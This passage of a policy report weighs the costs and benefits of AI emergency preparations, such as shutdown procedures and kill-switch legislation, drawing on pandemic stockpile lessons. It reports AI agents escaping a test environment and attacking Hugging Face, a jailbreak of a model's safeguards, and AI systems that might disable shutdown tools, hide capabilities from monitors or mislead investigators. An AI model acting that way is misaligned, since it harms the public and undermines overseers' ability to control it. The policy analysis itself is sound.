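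To test the second assumption, Nordhaus used data on economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to estimate how quickly collapses become rarer as they get worse. Assuming a tail exponent of 3, a cautious reading of most of the estimates, Nordhaus calculated that the theorem would hold only if the coefficient of risk aversion were at least 4, while economists often use about 2. The gap is probably smaller, because the threshold should equal the exponent as Nordhaus defined it when estimating it. That lowers the threshold to 3, or to 2.36 using the estimate for collapses of more than 70%. In any case, past collapses of national economies are weak evidence about an event that could kill everyone.

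Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem leaves out the effect of policy. A decision should depend on how much difference a policy makes, which can be finite even when the expected loss is not. For example, if no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much we spend on asteroid defense.

Emergency preparations work the same way. In the illustrative list of losses, every entry added $1 billion to the average loss. If each tenfold increase in damage made an emergency ten times less likely to be stoppable, each entry would add a tenth as much to the benefit of a shutdown procedure as the one before, so the total benefit would be finite.

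Weitzman had replied to the first critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), pointing out that Nordhaus's own climate models used the same utility function. If that function produces absurd results at the extremes, the models' results depend on it too. This is a fair point about any single best estimate, but it doesn't justify spending without limit, which Weitzman never endorsed. Weitzman wanted economists to ask what a measure costs and how much of the tail it removes, and called for research on emergency preparations such as cooling the planet quickly with particles in the stratosphere.

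### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Nordhaus also used the example of a killer asteroid to show what an unlimited loss would imply. If deflecting it cost $10 trillion, society should pay under Weitzman's utility function even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10²⁰, or far smaller. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over a wallet by promising a vast reward that is almost certainly a lie. A version of it arises for AI in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where a planner with ordinary risk aversion would give up almost all consumption to avoid human extinction.

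If a large enough imagined loss can justify anything, appealing to one doesn't help anyone choose what to do. This is a serious objection to expensive programs whose only justification is the size of the loss, but a much weaker objection to the shutdown procedure in the running example, for three reasons.

For the procedure to break even, the emergency must have a 0.06% chance of happening each year, which isn't tiny. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The break-even probability is 60 times that cutoff.

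The loss in the example is also not vast by the standards of this debate, because it is capped at $1 trillion. The mugger's offer fails once the reward is capped. A planner can test other proposals the same way, by capping the loss beforehand and checking whether the measure is still worth its cost.

Finally, people can inspect the mechanism by watching a live drill to see whether the servers stop. When nobody can explain how a project would prevent a catastrophe, there may be just as much reason to fear that it would cause one, in which case the two tiny probabilities cancel out.

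The same discipline should apply to objections. A shutdown order could conceivably set off a disaster worse than the one it was meant to stop, but that possibility deserves weight only if there is a plausible way for it to happen. Low cost also doesn't justify an endless list of measures. A thousand procedures at $15 million each would cost $15 billion a year, so a planner eventually has to compare them with one another.

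### Several catastrophes at once

The usual rule is to approve every project whose benefit exceeds its cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that this rule can fail when society faces several large dangers.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes will strike on a known date unless people avert them, and each would cut consumption in half. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and on that date. If only one catastrophe were coming, people would pay at most 33% to avert it. With both coming, they would pay up to 40% to avert one, because the other will leave them poorer and they will value what remains more. Averting either catastrophe therefore passes a cost-benefit test when considered on its own. But people would pay only 60% to avert both, rather than twice 40%. Once they have paid to avert one, they would pay at most 33% of what they have left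 to avert the other, which still costs 35%, so the best policy is to avert one catastrophe and accept the other.

Starting with the best single project and working down the list can miss the best plan. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes, A, B and C. Averting A is the best single project, and averting all three is better still, but the best plan is to avert only B and C.

Martin and Pindyck also tried rough numbers for seven real dangers. With risk aversion of 2, society should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With risk aversion of 4, it should also avert a climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. All seven pass the ordinary test in both cases. Martin and Pindyck call the inputs speculative, and AI is not among the seven, so the example shows only how much the choice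 can depend on one parameter.

The ordinary rule still works if the projects are few and very small compared with the economy. If every project were worth 2% of consumption and cost 1.5%, society should carry out only 17 of them with risk aversion of 2, and only 6 with risk aversion of 4. The illustrative shutdown procedure costs about one two-millionth of US GDP, so paying for it would not noticeably change what society can afford elsewhere.

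The benefits still need to be assessed together. Martin and Pindyck treat a policy that would prevent both nuclear and biological terrorism as one project against a combined danger. Similarly, a crisis channel that would help after loss of control, misuse or theft should be judged by comparing its combined benefits in all three emergencies with its cost, counted once.

### Deciding without a single probability

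Break-even reasoning settles the decision if nearly all credible estimates of the yearly probability fall on the same side of 0.06%. Otherwise, the planner needs another method.

One approach is to test measures against many sets of assumptions and choose one that does reasonably well in most of them. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes two formal versions. Under the max-min rule, a planner takes the option whose worst result is least bad. This is often too cautious, because only the most pessimistic assumption counts. Under the min-max regret rule, the planner works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and takes the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

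In the running example, again with illustrative numbers, a developer who bought the procedure regrets spending $15 million a year if there is no danger. A developer who didn't buy it regrets that most if the danger is at the top of the credible range. Under the regret rule, buying is better if the top of that range is above 0.12% a year, twice the break-even figure. If false activations might also be ten times as common as the developer thought, the largest regret from buying rises to $105 million a year, and buying is better only if the top of the range is above 0.48%.

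The rule needs no probabilities, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides which estimates are credible, because adding one extreme estimate can reverse the answer. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* concludes that none of the usual methods gives policymakers a unique solution.

A planner might prefer to wait for better evidence. The value of keeping a choice open, which economists call option value, can favor either waiting or acting. Weitzman noted that greenhouse gases are very hard to remove once they have built up, which favors acting early, but that money sunk into clean energy may be impossible to recover, which favors waiting. Cheap preparations are an easier case because a company can cancel a program of drills after a year but can't reverse a catastrophe.

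Suppose the shutdown procedure takes two years to set up, at $5 million a year. After one year, research will settle whether the yearly chance of the emergency is zero or 0.2%. If the company starts now and the danger is real, it gets one extra year of protection, worth $35 million after costs. If there is no danger, it stops and has wasted $5 million. Starting now is worthwhile if there is at least a 1-in-8 chance that the danger is real. That is an average probability of 0.025% a year, less than half the ordinary break-even figure.

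Starting before the research is done has an advantage because the procedure takes time to set up and the company can cancel it later. If the company could set it up overnight, it should wait for the research. If it could never cancel the procedure, it would need much stronger evidence before starting, as would a legislature considering a law that would be hard to repeal.

### Capability-based planning

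All these methods can be used only after somebody has proposed a measure. Mengesha and colleagues, from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and the University of Oxford, ask how a government should decide which measures to consider. They object to ranking AI risks by likelihood and preparing for the top few, because even the most likely scenario will probably not happen as written. They would rather identify what a government must be able to do across many different futures, an approach defense planners have used for decades.

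They start with a library of just under 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class, they chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. For loss of control, the features are whether access to the AI system is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. This method is meant to keep the scenarios varied. An earlier US planning effort derived its list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism, and this skewed the list toward terrorism.

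In their scheme, a capability is an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed AI system, and they list 65 of them. For each scenario, the raters find the first moment when a well-meaning government would know that it should use the capability and would be able to. They then answer yes or no to whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

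A government can then pick out capabilities according to what it cares about. Mengesha and colleagues tried five rules:

- No-regret: the capability helps and its side effects are tolerable.
- Decisive-only: it changes the course of the crisis, again with tolerable side effects.
- Do-no-harm: it helps, and using it costs the government only money and effort.
- Load-bearing: it helps and has no substitute.
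- Worst-case: it helps and has no substitute in a scenario that threatens human existence.

In a pilot, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilizing institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed system was decisive in 32%, more than any other capability. Coordination helps in nearly every crisis but rarely ends one. The capabilities needed only in the existential scenarios were all forms of containment, applied to computing, models, deployed systems and infrastructure.

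The team judged that a government could not reliably improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities it rated. The gap between what was needed and what could be improvised was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies can do more of the work. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so "any one gap voids the response".

These results are weak evidence. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of using a panel of outside experts. Four of the five rules set the same minimum for effectiveness and so tend to favor the same capabilities, which makes the agreement among the rules less impressive. The scenarios carry no explicit weights, but the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the results. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a different team would have built a different library.

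The method also doesn't show which of the recommended capabilities a government already has, or what should trigger their use. It doesn't compare costs either, so a capability needed in many scenarios could still be a bad purchase. A planner could use the scenario library to draw up a list of capabilities and break-even reasoning to shorten it. The pilot's cheapest recommendations are to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and to check which working relationships with AI companies and allies already exist. These would need little scenario analysis or break-even reasoning.

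### Funding the weakest link

One gap can spoil a single measure as well as a whole response. A shutdown works only if somebody detects the emergency, somebody has the authority to order the shutdown, the order reaches the people who must carry it out, and the procedure works. These requirements are complements, meaning that meeting one is worth more when the others are met.

Suppose each of the four links works 84% of the time and that they fail independently. Readiness is then 0.84⁴, or about 50%, the figure in the running example. If one link works only 20% of the time, readiness falls to 12% and the yearly benefit drops from $25 million to about $6 million, well below the $15 million cost.

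Even if the three strong links became perfect, readiness would reach only 20% and the benefit only $10 million. Raising the weak link by ten percentage points adds about $3 million a year, while raising one of the strong links by the same amount adds about $0.7 million. The weak link should therefore get the money first, unless improving it costs more than about four times as much per point as improving a strong one.

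Real links may not fail independently. A network outage, for example, could disable both the alarm and the phones. If each link has an 84% chance of working, readiness could be anywhere from 36% to 84%, depending on how often the failures coincide. The procedure is worthwhile across that whole range because it needs readiness of only 30%. If one link has only a 20% chance of working, readiness can't exceed 20%, and the procedure loses money however the failures are related.

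In July 2026, OpenAI's weakest link was detection, so the company should have spent money there first. Weak detection is especially bad financially, because the company still pays for false activations while it misses most real emergencies. If authority is the weak link instead, fewer mistaken orders will get through too, so false activations will cost less.

Backups are one way to make a capability more reliable. Two independent alarms that each catch 60% of emergencies will together catch 84%, although the second may also add false alarms. When a response depends on many capabilities, each must be much more reliable. If it depends on 12, as in the most demanding of Mengesha and colleagues' scenarios, and each works 84% of the time, the whole response works only 12% of the time. To reach 50%, each would have to work about 94% of the time, so removing one from the plan may be cheaper than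 improving all 12.

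## What pandemic stockpiles teach about holding things in reserve

Hardly anyone has had to use an AI emergency preparation, so there is little evidence about how reliable one would be after years of disuse. Pandemic reserves offer a useful comparison because governments have had to use them, some after a decade of neglect, and auditors have examined the results.

### Masks and ventilators in the United States

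The United States set up a national stockpile of medicines in 1998, initially for chemical or biological attacks. In 2006 Congress paid to add 104 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles, in case of a flu pandemic, according to a Bloomberg News report quoted by The Daily Wire. When a flu pandemic came in 2009, the stockpile supplied 85 million N95s. The manufacturers' trade group called for immediate restocking, but the government mostly did not replace the masks, according to the Press Democrat headline *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*.

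When Covid-19 arrived, the stockpile had about 12 million N95s to distribute, a seventh of the 2009 figure. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), a report by the US health department's inspector general, found little wrong with the deliveries. The stockpile shipped 90% of its pandemic supplies in three rounds between March 11 and March 24, 2020. A drill that tested only deliveries would have missed the shortage.

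The shelves were empty partly because the stockpile's budget had stayed roughly flat since 2002 while its duties grew. The stockpile had to store every new drug or vaccine that other agencies developed for it and replace each one when it expired. The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020) reported that its budget was about $600 million a year. Until 2018 the stockpile belonged to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and its officials said they could not ask for more money without taking it from the agency's other programs.

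Officials didn't have enough money to stockpile everything, so they gave priority to drugs that nobody sold commercially and assumed that hospitals could buy masks. The same test rules out AI preparations that a competent manager could buy on the day of the emergency, and it is usually sensible. It failed for masks because a pandemic makes every hospital in the world want them at once, and both hospitals and manufacturers were keeping as little inventory as they could. Planners need to ask whether they could still buy the item during the emergency.

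Nobody corrected the assumption in time. The expert group that advised on purchases did not meet from 2018 to 2020, during a reorganization, so purchases still followed a 2016 review of the stockpile's contents. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the health department completed no annual reviews to guide purchases for fiscal years 2020 through 2022. Healthcare Dive reports that, after the pandemic began, the stockpile received $6.1 billion in Covid relief funds for supplies in 2020 and 2021, compared with nearly $5 billion for all its other supplies from 2015 to 2021.

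The government had also tried to stockpile cheap ventilators but never received any. According to a New York Times investigation, reposted as *Project Aura*, officials convened experts in 2007 and hoped to buy up to 40,000 portable machines after regulators approved the design in 2010 or 2011. Each would cost less than $3,000, for a total of at most $120 million. Newport Medical Instruments, a small Californian company, won a $6.7 million contract and built a prototype that met the price. Then Covidien, a much larger company that sold ventilators at ordinary prices, bought Newport and ended the contract. The law firm Constantine Cannon, summarizing the Times' reporting, says Covidien was unhappy about making the cheaper model, which is plausible because each one sold might have replaced a more profitable sale.

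The health department's next attempt, in 2014, shows that an option to buy is of little use in an emergency if delivery takes three years. The department agreed to pay Philips $13.8 million for a design, with an option to buy 10,000 ventilators at $3,280 each, according to ProPublica's *A company promised cheap ventilators to the government, never delivered*. Regulators cleared the machine in July 2019, and the department ordered it that September. But the contract gave Philips almost a year to produce the first ventilator and two more years to finish the order, according to ProPublica's *Taxpayers paid millions to design a low-cost ventilator for a pandemic*. None had arrived when Covid-19 began to spread. The department then agreed to a $647 million deal for Philips ventilators at about four times the price. By the time it cut that deal short, it had 120,000 ventilators and no shortage.

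### Expired vaccine and a disputed drug

Jynneos, a vaccine originally developed for use after a smallpox attack, also protects against mpox, a related disease. Becker's Hospital Review's *US let 28M monkeypox vaccine doses expire*, citing the New York Times, reports that nearly 28 million doses in the US stockpile had passed their three-year expiry date by 2017. (ASCP's *Nearly 20M Doses Of Monkeypox Vaccine Reportedly Expired In US Before Outbreak* (2022) gives a lower figure from the same Times report, perhaps because it counts what the stockpile held at one time.) Instead of replacing them, officials put the money into a longer-lasting freeze-dried version, which went years without approval. When mpox broke out in the United States in May 2022, about 2,400 usable doses remained, enough for 1,200 people.

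It was reasonable to want the new version, because a longer shelf life would have made the stockpile cheaper to maintain. But the government should not have let the old doses run out before the new ones existed. Keeping even a million doses would have covered the gap far better, and by August the government had rushed to rebuild its supply to about that level.

The United Kingdom stockpiled the antiviral drug Tamiflu without knowing how well it worked. Between 2006–07 and 2012–13, the health department bought nearly 40 million units for £424 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013). It spent another £136 million on a second antiviral. In 2013, experts broadly agreed that Tamiflu shortened the illness but disagreed on whether it prevented serious complications or deaths, although preventing them was the main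 reason to stockpile it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the results of clinical trials were routinely withheld. Richard Bacon, a leading member of the committee, said the case for a stockpile of that size was "based on judgment rather than on evidence", as the South China Morning Post's *British MPs criticise millions spent stockpiling Tamiflu* reported.

Buying drugs before the evidence is complete can still be the right decision. The two drugs cost an average of £80 million a year. Suppose a severe flu pandemic has a 2% chance each year and the government values each life saved at £2 million. The stockpile then pays for itself if it saves 2,000 lives per pandemic, which even a modestly effective drug might do in a country of more than 60 million people. Spending £560 million without first getting the full trial results is harder to defend, because the trials had already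 taken place.

The department also wrote off about a quarter of its Tamiflu. HFMA's *NHS under fire over Tamiflu stockpile* attributes £74 million of the loss, or 6.5 million units, to poor record-keeping by the National Health Service during the 2009 pandemic. Some of that medicine may have been good, but nobody could show this without storage records.

### Finland's emergency supplies

Finland is a more encouraging case. It kept its Cold War stockpiles, while Norway, Sweden and Denmark had mostly abandoned theirs, according to a New York Times report reposted in Raivaaja's *Finland, ‘Prepper Nation of the Nordics,’ Isn’t Worried About Masks*. In 2020 Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency and the fund it manages had a balance sheet of about €2 billion, or roughly €360 for each of the country's 5.5 million people.

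Many of Finland's reserves are things that people use anyway. Finland stores enough grain for nine months and rotates it so that the oldest leaves first (Raivaaja, *Finland is ready for the next crisis*). *Pandemic preparedness and response regulations in Finland* (Karreinen, Rautiainen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar arrangement in healthcare. Importers, sellers and healthcare providers must by law hold set amounts of critical medicines, and the national pandemic plan called for each healthcare facility to keep three to six months' worth of the essential materials it normally used.

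Finland's government opened its emergency stock of medical supplies on March 23, 2020, for the first time since the Second World War. The National Audit Office later concluded that the country had mostly kept essential goods available. The emergency supply agency's fund also paid to keep cargo ships running when the pandemic threatened Finland's sea freight.

Protective equipment was the main exception. Some of the stored masks had expired, although a state research center had tested expired equipment in February, a month before the stockpile opened. Finland remained short of protective equipment until late spring, according to SGI's *Finland Report* (2021). The Nomad Today's *Trash-masks scandal* reported that the agency, hurrying to buy more, paid €10 million for masks and respirators that turned out to be useless. Its chief executive resigned. The Finnish auditors recommended that the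 agency ensure it could quickly find enough skilled buyers in a crisis.

Finland also had fairly few Covid deaths, but mostly for reasons other than its stockpile. Karreinen and colleagues note that the country is sparsely populated and that waves of infection arrived a few weeks later than in southern and central Europe, which gave officials time to learn from other countries. They also found that the national plan, which assumed an influenza pandemic, did not suit Covid-19. The government replaced it in May 2020.

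Even this reserve is under financial strain. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) reports that, adjusted for inflation, yearly income from the fee that supports the fund has almost halved since the early 2000s and no longer covers storage costs. Stored goods make up most of the fund's €2.1 billion, so little is available as cash. An idle fund is also an easy source of money for agencies whose own budgets are too small. Finland's has been left to pay other agencies' ordinary bills, including salaries at the national cybersecurity center.

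### Storing a product or the ability to make it

A government can store a product or pay for the ability to make it quickly. A stored product is available at once, but it ages and may be wrong for the emergency that comes. Production capacity can make something that did not exist before the emergency, such as a vaccine against a new virus, but it takes time to start and is useless without trained staff and raw materials.

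Most plans need some of each. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency's *Security of supply in Finland* describes its buffers of grain and oil as a way to buy time for companies and public bodies to start their own contingency plans. This suggests a simple rule for how much to store:

stock needed = daily shortfall × days until new production can fill it

Suppose a country would need an extra 2 million masks a day in a pandemic, and its factories would take 90 days to start supplying them. It would need to store 180 million masks. If it paid factories to be ready within 30 days, it could store 60 million. The contract would be worthwhile if it cost less per year than storing and replacing the other 120 million.

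RUSI's commentary *Lessons from Coronavirus* (2020) argues that Finland should stockpile capacity instead of materials, chiefly by training more people for emergencies. This goes too far, because a factory that takes a month to start can't supply anything during that month. Reserve capacity can also fail. During the pandemic, Emergent BioSolutions, which had contracts to keep vaccine production in reserve, could not deliver Johnson & Johnson's vaccine as agreed because of cross-contamination.

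Companies have little reason to keep enough spare capacity on their own. Covid vaccines sold for $6 to $40 a dose, but in early 2021 the capacity to make one more course per year was worth about $5,800 to society, according to an estimate cited by Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. They ask whether governments should pay for the capacity before the next pandemic.

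### The case for spare vaccine capacity

Glennerster and colleagues first estimate how often pandemics happen. Large ones are too rare to count over a few decades, but over centuries medicine and living conditions change. They therefore follow earlier researchers in splitting the problem in two. They take the relative frequency of mild and severe epidemics from 271 epidemics since 1600, and the overall rate from the most recent 20 years of data, seven of which had a detectable epidemic. With their numbers filled in, the model is approximately:

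yearly chance of an epidemic at least as severe as *i* = 0.133 ÷ (1 + 125 × *i*)^0.71

Here *i* is the number of deaths per year for every 1,000 people in the world. For Covid-19 it was about 0.32, which gives a chance of about 1% a year of an epidemic that severe. Among severe epidemics, one ten times deadlier is only about five times rarer. A distribution like this has no finite average without a cap, so Glennerster and colleagues cap severity at 17.8, the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu.

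They then calculate the cost of each level of severity by adding three losses. They value deaths at $1.3 million each, estimate lost economic output from a line fitted to five past epidemics, and assume that losses from disrupted schooling rise in proportion to lost output. On average, pandemics cost the world $712 billion a year, and deaths account for 73% of that.

The proposed program would spend $60 billion on factories and supply chains and about $5 billion a year to maintain them. The factories could make 24 billion courses of vaccine a year. That is far more courses than there are people, because planners would have to prepare factories for many candidate vaccines before knowing which ones worked. The goal is to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months, about seven months sooner than if governments started building when the pandemic began. For the next significant pandemic alone,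 the extra benefits have a present value of $539 billion and the extra costs $35 billion, a net gain of $504 billion.

The comparison is fair because governments in the alternative case also build factories as fast as they can before any vaccine is approved. The gain stays large when the researchers change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Net gain (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
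| None | 504 |
| Pandemics half as likely | 293 |
| Vaccines can prevent 30% of the harm, not 50% | 288 |
| 20% of the capacity is assigned to vaccines that succeed, not 30% | 425 |
| Future discounted at 6% a year, not 4% | 328 |
| No cap on severity short of extinction | 1,255 |

Glennerster and colleagues also found that pandemics would have to be 20 times rarer than they estimate for the program to stop being worthwhile, if everything else stayed the same.

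The least convincing assumption is that drug companies will rent the factories between pandemics to make routine vaccines, covering 70% of the cost. The equations apply this 70% to the initial $60 billion as well as to maintenance. But the program consists of capacity beyond what ordinary vaccination needs, so it is unclear who would rent most of it. With no rental income, the equations give a net gain of about $400 billion, which is still excellent.

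The gain is much smaller if several assumptions are wrong at once. If pandemics are half as likely as assumed, vaccines can prevent only 30% of the harm, and only 20% of the capacity goes to successful vaccines, the gain falls to about $130 billion. Without rental income, it falls to about $15 billion. A smaller program would be safer. Half the capacity would initially cost $30 billion and, under the original assumptions, produce a gain of $303 billion.

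The model also assumes that the money and the factories will last until the pandemic comes. By its formula, an epidemic at least half as severe as Covid-19 happens about once every 65 years, which is a long time to keep paying $5 billion a year for something that looks unnecessary. When demand for Covid vaccines fell, companies were reportedly shutting down some of the capacity they had just built. To break even, the program needs only about an 8% chance of working when a pandemic comes, or about 27% without rental income. To keep the factories ready, Glennerster and colleagues would encourage owners to make other vaccines in them, since regular production brings in money and shows that the equipment works.

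An international agreement would help, because each country benefits when others build capacity, but it is not essential. Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, from running a program alone.

### Applying this to AI

AI preparations go out of date, as stockpiled goods do. People on a contact list change jobs, and evaluators may learn little about the next generation of models from tests written for the current one. Knowing when something will expire doesn't guarantee that anyone will replace it, as the Jynneos doses show. An organization should include replacement in the carrying cost of an AI preparation from the start, and commit that money before the preparation starts to look unnecessary.

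Planners also tend to stockpile for the emergency they already have in mind. The US stockpile concentrated on anthrax, smallpox, flu and similar threats. It had few diagnostic tests because planners expected a flu whose victims would have obvious symptoms, but people without symptoms also spread Covid-19. An AI company could make the same mistake by designing its whole response around agents that escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A tool that can halt any workload would help in more emergencies than a script that halts one particular test, just as a general-purpose factory can help against more diseases than a stored drug for one of them. Finland's fund was useful in 2020 partly because the agency could spend it on shipping, a non-medical need.

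Reserves with an everyday use seem to last better. Finland's reserve grain stays fresh because it moves through the food supply. A shutdown tool that engineers use for routine stops is less likely to break unnoticed, and evaluators with regular work are easier to keep than evaluators who only wait for an emergency.

But using something every day doesn't guarantee a surplus in an emergency. American hospitals used masks every day and still ran short, because they had ordered only what they needed for normal work. Capacity in use may also be too valuable to divert. Very few factories that made childhood vaccines switched to Covid vaccines, and health authorities might not have wanted them to. An AI company that relies on its ordinary staff and computing in an emergency should therefore decide beforehand which work to drop.

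The comparison with pandemics fails most clearly on probability. Glennerster and colleagues could estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic from centuries of epidemics, but there has never been an AI catastrophe from which to make a similar estimate. Their vaccine program would still be worth its cost if pandemics were 20 times less likely, but experts' estimates of AI risk differ by more than a factor of 20. The large return on vaccine capacity is therefore not evidence that AI preparations would have a similar return.

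A pandemic does harm for months or years, so even a late vaccine saves many lives. Some AI emergencies would leave no time for late help, which favors preparations that are ready immediately. Unlike a virus, an AI system might also work against the response by disabling shutdown tools or misleading the people investigating it.

Finally, a government that sends out masks unnecessarily loses little more than the masks. The vaccine calculation includes no cost for false activation, which was the largest cost in the illustrative shutdown example.

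## Writing emergency powers in advance

A legal power costs a government almost nothing to hold in reserve, since it needs no warehouse and lasts until somebody repeals it. Emergency laws more often cause trouble because officials find new uses for them than because officials neglect them, as they did the stockpiled masks that failed in 2020.

In early December 2026 the United States still had no statute written for halting a dangerous AI model. Two bipartisan bills in the House of Representatives would create one. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has a longer and more careful section on emergency orders. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into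 House* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted a vote before this Congress ends in early January. Any bill not passed by then would have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

Three other American proposals are less complete. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wants the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senate negotiators have discussed a power to block the release of unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026, drawing on a Reuters report).

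| Proposal | Who would hold the power | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee, late November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in the House; sponsor outlined changes on November 19 without new text |
| California recommendations | The state | Recommendations published November 18; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Not specified in the announcement | Outline published November 19; no bill text |
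| Senate draft | The federal government, to an extent still under discussion | In negotiation in mid-September; no text |

### What the law already allows

Anyone drafting a new power should first find out what officials would do without it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

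So the government could already act quickly, but with a law made for another purpose. Export law controls who receives a technology, and an American hacker was as dangerous as a foreign one, so the order was too narrow on paper. In practice, it was far too broad. It would also have helped little in July, when the dangerous models were running inside OpenAI.

Other existing laws work more slowly. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, four months after it happened, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). A lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it can't stop a running model.

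Laws that require companies to report incidents matter more, because officials can't use a power if they don't know there is a reason to. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* explains. Newsom's recommendations would shorten the 15 days to 48 hours for most incidents and keep the 24-hour rule. The AI Kill Switch Act also allows 15 days, with no faster deadline for urgent cases.

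On about July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. It shut down the last copy of the model on July 29. A 15-day reporting deadline would have run until August 4, after the emergency was over. A 48-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to tell officials by July 22, while copies were still running.

The European Union is further along. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine companies that refuse. But this power covers models on the market, so it is a poor fit for a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission also depends on companies for information. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, companies report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues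 (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. But OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the legal duty may be part of the reason.

Britain's fallback is a general law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make emergency regulations with nearly the force of an act of Parliament if existing law would be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament has not approved them. Ministers could probably use them against a dangerous AI system if it threatened serious harm to people in the UK, but they would have to write the details during the emergency.

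China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues describe guidelines from September 2025 that sort incidents involving generative AI into four levels of severity and cover every phase from prevention to recovery. The plan brings AI emergencies into the national emergency system, which most countries have not done, but it is less clear what officials would order a company to do. Zhang and colleagues consider China's measures for preventing AI catastrophes underdeveloped, and say current rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems.

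### Who decides, and on what finding

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce decides after consulting a new under secretary for AI security, who has no veto. Both bills give the decision to one political appointee whom the president can fire.

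Letting one official issue emergency orders is fast, but it leaves the power open to political use. A proposed California ballot initiative would give the power to a commission instead, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. A commission is harder to pressure but may take longer to convene. A drafter could get both speed and resistance to pressure by letting one official issue a short-term order and requiring a commission to approve anything longer. The FRONTIER Act already has two stages, but the Secretary controls both. A company that objects to the first order gets a hearing before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks.

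State and federal officials could also give conflicting orders. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, which would invalidate California's 48-hour deadline. A state shutdown power is not on that list and might survive. If it did, California would have the authority to stop a model but less information about when to do so. Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan's November 19 changes would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want to let states go further.

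The two House bills differ most in their triggers. For an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, a "covered incident" must already have happened. Any of the following counts:

- something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
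- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

This trigger is too late and too broad. The department could not act on convincing evidence that a disaster was about to happen. Yet the last item could describe a coding agent that cheats on a customer's task, which is a routine fault. A trigger is meant to restrain officials with poor judgment, who might shut down a major model over such a fault even though the bill requires the order to be proportionate.

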